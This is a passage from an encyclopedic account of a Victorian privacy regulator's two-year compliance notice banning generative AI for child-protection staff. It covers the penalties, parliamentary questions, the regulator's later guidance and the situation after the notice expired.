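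OVIC also left AI features in commonly used search engines off the list of tools to block. It gave no reason, but blocking them might have meant blocking the search engines. The exemption appears only in action 2. The direction in action 1 covered "any" web-based generative AI text tool, so on a plain reading, workers could open those features but were still not supposed to use them for official duties.

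### Penalties and review

The maximum penalty for failing to comply with the notice is 600 penalty units for an individual and 3,000 for a body corporate. According to the Victorian Government's *Indexation of fees and penalties*, a unit was worth $197.59 in 2024–25, which makes the maximum fines $118,554 and $592,770. The Victoria Government Gazette's *Fixing the Value of a Fee Unit and a Penalty Unit* (2026) shows that the unit had risen to $209.10 by the end of the notice's term, which raised the larger fine to $627,300.

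It is doubtful whether the department could have been made to pay. Under section 8 of the PDP Act, as it stood in April 2020, nothing in the act made the Crown liable to prosecution, and a government department is ordinarily part of the Crown. OVIC does not discuss this in the notice or the report. It also says it prosecutes only in the most serious cases. The notifications, the six-monthly reports and the prospect of bad publicity were probably a more realistic way to hold the department to the order.

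The department and anyone else whose interests the decision affected normally had until 1 October 2024 to ask the state's administrative tribunal for a review. Under section 82 of the Victorian act, a notice does not take effect until that period has ended, so the department would not have committed an offence on 24 September if it had missed that day's deadline for its direction to staff. McCannon accepted the findings before the review period ended.

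### How the department could end the ban early

OVIC based the ban on the limits of AI tools and of the department's controls in 2024, and it accepted that both could change. If language models became much better at understanding context, or the department improved its controls, it could apply to have actions 2, 3 or 4 removed before the two years ended. McCannon noted this option in her letter.

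Even for a better model, OVIC required any application to include evidence of additional controls, and for child protection it wanted "the highest standards of verifiable evidence". It accepted that some uses might be less risky than others but did not name any, and it did not explain how the department should test a tool that its child-protection workers were not allowed to use. The department could perhaps have run trials on invented case files with staff from outside Child Protection, but it would have had to persuade OVIC that the results applied to real families.

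## Compliance with the ban, public reaction and later rules

The department had to report to OVIC on how well the ban was working, but none of the six actions required anyone to tell the public. The little public information about compliance comes from a short exchange in parliament and from OVIC's later reports and testimony.

### The minister's answers in October 2024

On 16 October 2024, about three weeks after OVIC published its findings, the opposition politician Georgie Crozier raised the case in the state's upper house. The Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records her questions and the replies from Lizzie Blandthorn, the Minister for Children.

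Crozier asked Blandthorn to confirm that the department had complied with OVIC's direction to ban generative AI for child-protection staff by 24 September. Blandthorn answered that the department had itself referred the matter to OVIC and was "acting on the recommendations of OVIC".

Blandthorn's reply did not confirm that the department had complied with the ban, and it wrongly called a binding order "recommendations". She could not have confirmed full compliance, because the department had until 5 November to start blocking tools. But the deadline for telling staff not to use them had passed 22 days before her reply, so she could have said whether the department had met it.

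Crozier then asked for a guarantee that the department had identified every child-protection document that staff might have drafted with AI. She noted that OVIC had described how hard it was to tell AI text from the work unit's existing poor practice. Blandthorn called this "a perfectly valid question" and said she had asked the department the same thing. But she answered about the ban, saying the department's secretary had told her that Child Protection was taking OVIC's recommendations seriously and implementing them as OVIC required.

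Blandthorn could not honestly have given the guarantee, because the department had reviewed the files of only one unit. Telling parliament that would have been more useful.

She also told the house that she was "not a technical person" and was relying on advice. The exchange is therefore good evidence that the department told its minister it was complying, but weak evidence of actual compliance.

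### What OVIC has said since

Parliament's Integrity and Oversight Committee, which examines OVIC's performance, questioned Morrison and Dixon on 25 November 2024, 20 days after the blocks were due to start. Morrison mentioned the investigation and the compliance notice, and said OVIC was trying to keep AI out of high-risk environments such as child protection. No member asked whether the department had blocked anything, and neither commissioner raised it.

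Two of Dixon's remarks that day were nevertheless relevant to compliance. In one, Dixon thought that 13 recommendations made to Victoria Police in 2012 were still outstanding. OVIC's predecessor had set no deadline for them. The notice to the department at least avoided that mistake by setting a date for every action.

Dixon also said OVIC would not deploy Microsoft Copilot in its own office. OVIC had recently needed to record a presentation, and she found out afterwards that Microsoft had required it to turn on Copilot to do so. If even the privacy regulator could turn on Copilot unintentionally, the department could not expect to switch it off once for Child Protection staff and leave it unchecked for two years.

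Two of the department's four progress reports had fallen due by November 2025, when OVIC published its next annual report. The *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) covers the investigation up to the issue of the notice, but not the department's response to it.

Elsewhere in the same report, OVIC gives more detail about the department's record on freedom of information. Among complaints that OVIC closed in the first half of 2025, it found 81 cases in which the department had missed the legal deadline for a decision, and the average wait in those cases was 335 days. It also credited the department with raising the share of requests it handled on time from 24% to 43% in a year. OVIC could have published similar information about the AI ban, even just a sentence confirming that the blocks were in place. Someone who wanted the progress reports could try requesting them from the department under freedom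 of information law, though on those figures the wait could be long.

The committee held its next hearing with OVIC on 16 February 2026. Nobody mentioned the case or the notice, according to the transcript in the Integrity and Oversight Committee's *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2023/24 and 2024/25* (2026). The committee later sent written questions, including one about what OVIC had learned from its work on generative AI. OVIC's answers, which the committee dates to 20 April, appear in its *IOC*. OVIC summarised its findings against the department and said they held important lessons for other public bodies. It again did not say whether the department had complied, although a third progress report had been due in March.

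The Integrity and Oversight Committee tabled its final report on 13 August 2026, three weeks before the fourth and last progress report was due.

OVIC's silence is weak evidence of whether the department complied. If the department did everything on time, OVIC may have thought there was nothing to announce. But Morrison told the February 2026 hearing that OVIC was making more use of preliminary inquiries, in which it gets agencies to admit and fix problems without a full investigation. If OVIC dealt with a lapse by the department in a similarly informal way, the public might never hear of it.

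### Press and legal reaction

The trade publication HRD, which misdated the worker's use of ChatGPT, also overstated the order's scope. It reported that the department had to ban "its employees" from using generative AI, but the order covered only those in Child Protection. Blandthorn was more accurate, telling parliament that other parts of the department were still using AI, for instance in electronic diaries.

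Law firms saw the case as a warning to employers. Corrs Chambers Westgarth treated it as a national first, while Maddocks concentrated on the rules. *OVIC's updated resources for use of GenAI tools* (2025), the third in its series on OVIC's AI guidance, offered public bodies practical commentary on applying them.

Lawyers who advise employers will ask how an organisation can avoid the same trouble. Their articles and the exchanges in parliament don't show whether the ban was good for children or made child-protection work harder. Child-protection workers and the families their work affects might see the order quite differently, and neither group can be assumed to have supported or opposed it.

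OVIC counted 5,507 visits to the investigation report in the 2024–25 financial year, compared with 4,002 to its guidance on ChatGPT and other public tools.

OVIC's later summaries slightly distort the case. In its annual report and April 2026 answers, as in its media release, OVIC states as fact that the worker entered names into ChatGPT. In the April answers, it also dates the investigation report to November 2024, two months after the actual date.

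### How OVIC's guidance on public tools developed

OVIC first issued guidance on generative AI in October 2023, in a statement on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The ChatGPT case cannot have prompted it, because the department did not notify OVIC of the incident until December.

The second was OVIC's February 2024 statement on ChatGPT. ChatGPT was spreading quickly through workplaces, so OVIC had plenty of reason to write about it even without the incident. OVIC knew about the incident by then, but it may not have prompted the statement.

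On 27 February 2024, OVIC also wrote to the heads of all government departments and to Victoria Police to ask how their staff were using generative AI. OVIC told the committee that the government's joint reply in April showed that agencies generally knew about their official AI projects but knew much less about what individual employees were doing, so the families department's ignorance of its own staff's AI use was evidently common.

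This casts doubt on some figures that OVIC collected later that year from public bodies' security plans. In those plans, 48% of organisations reported that they were not using generative AI, 20% that they were and 26% that they planned to, while 5% were unsure. An organisation that has not bought an AI tool may sincerely answer "not using" while hundreds of its staff use ChatGPT every week. The 48% figure is probably best read as the share of organisations that knew of no official use.

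OVIC revised its guidance on public tools twice more. According to the version history in OVIC's current text, it widened the guidance in March 2025 from ChatGPT to all publicly available generative AI tools, and in June 2026 it clarified what it expects when public bodies use generative AI in making decisions. (The annual report puts the first of these changes in February 2025.)

Under the current version, staff should not enter any personal information into public tools. They may enter other government information only if it is already public or approved for release.

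OVIC also wants public bodies not to use these tools for decisions, assessments or other administrative work that could have consequences for individuals. Using a public tool to help assess the risk to a child would go against this guidance even if the worker had entered nothing that could identify the family.

One of OVIC's invented scenarios resembles the child-protection case. A public employee uses a public AI tool to write a report on whether a prisoner should get parole, including the risk assessment, and recommends refusal without doing any independent analysis. The team manager in the child-protection case approved the report, but the supervisor in this scenario notices the flawed reasoning and rewrites the report. OVIC still counts breaches of at least four privacy rules in the scenario, because the prisoner's information has already gone to the company that owns the tool.

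OVIC also expects public bodies to assess the security risks before using a public tool, train staff on which tools they may use and for what purposes, and have staff check the output. If personal information does go into a public tool, the public body should notify OVIC.

Agencies are expected to report their incidents but may then be investigated for them, a tension Morrison acknowledged at the November 2024 hearing. The families department reported itself and received a binding order and a lot of bad publicity. Another agency might decide to keep quiet, although OVIC told the committee in 2026 that organisations had reported incidents in which staff put personal information into public tools.

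OVIC cites the child-protection case in a footnote to the current guidance, as an example of the privacy problems that follow when personal information is entered into a public tool. The footnote repeats the wrong publication date of November 2024. OVIC does not say that the case led to either revision. When it told the committee about its influence on the Victorian Government's own guideline for public servants, it credited its broader work on the different risks of public and enterprise tools rather than the case.

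### The looser rules for enterprise tools

OVIC has different rules for AI products that an organisation buys and runs inside its own systems. Its *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), which replaced the October 2023 statement on Copilot, allows public bodies to use such tools with personal information if they first assess the security and privacy risks.

A single privacy assessment for the whole organisation will probably not be enough. OVIC wants a separate one for each use of the tool, or for each business unit with a distinct purpose for it. It also warns that a tool may be inappropriate for some high-risk functions or units. It doesn't name any, but Child Protection seems an obvious candidate.

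OVIC asks for care whenever using an enterprise tool could significantly affect someone, including at the early stages of a decision. This covers summarising evidence if the summary materially helps the organisation decide. A child-protection worker who used Copilot to condense case notes before writing a risk assessment would therefore need to take care, even if the worker wrote the whole assessment without it.

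OVIC illustrates the danger with a hypothetical complaints officer who uses an enterprise tool to cut a 20-page complaint to two pages, then sends the summary to the department the complaint is about. The complainant had asked for $20,000, but the department considers the matter trivial and offers $1,000. When she sees the summary, she believes it left out crucial allegations and minimised the harm she suffered. OVIC considers this a likely breach of IPP 3, the rule on accuracy, even though the tool was secure.

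Dixon made the same point at the November 2024 hearing. She said the risk was "slightly less" when a model runs internally and the data does not travel, but that an agency could still end up storing incorrect information, which would also breach the law.

The two sets of guidance leave a lot to each organisation's judgment, and neither requires organisations to block anything. The order that applied to Child Protection was much stricter while it lasted.

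### When the two years ended

The department's duties to block the listed tools, look for new ones and prevent Child Protection staff from using Copilot ended on 5 November 2026. There appears to be no public record that OVIC varied, extended or replaced the notice, or that the department asked it to. It is unclear whether the department has kept the blocks, which the notice did not require it to remove.

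The direction to staff is different, because the notice set a date for issuing it but no date for withdrawing it. On a plain reading, child-protection workers are still not supposed to use ChatGPT or similar tools in their official duties. If the department has lifted the blocks, it is again relying on staff to follow a written rule, which OVIC said in 2024 was not enough for child protection.

The position on Copilot has probably changed more. During the two years, the department would have had to satisfy OVIC, with verifiable evidence, before giving Copilot to child-protection workers. Under the enterprise guidance, the department makes the privacy assessment itself and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The direction to staff may still prevent them from using Copilot, since it also covers tools that connect to an outside AI service, but it is debatable whether a copy of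 Copilot running inside the department's own systems is such a tool.
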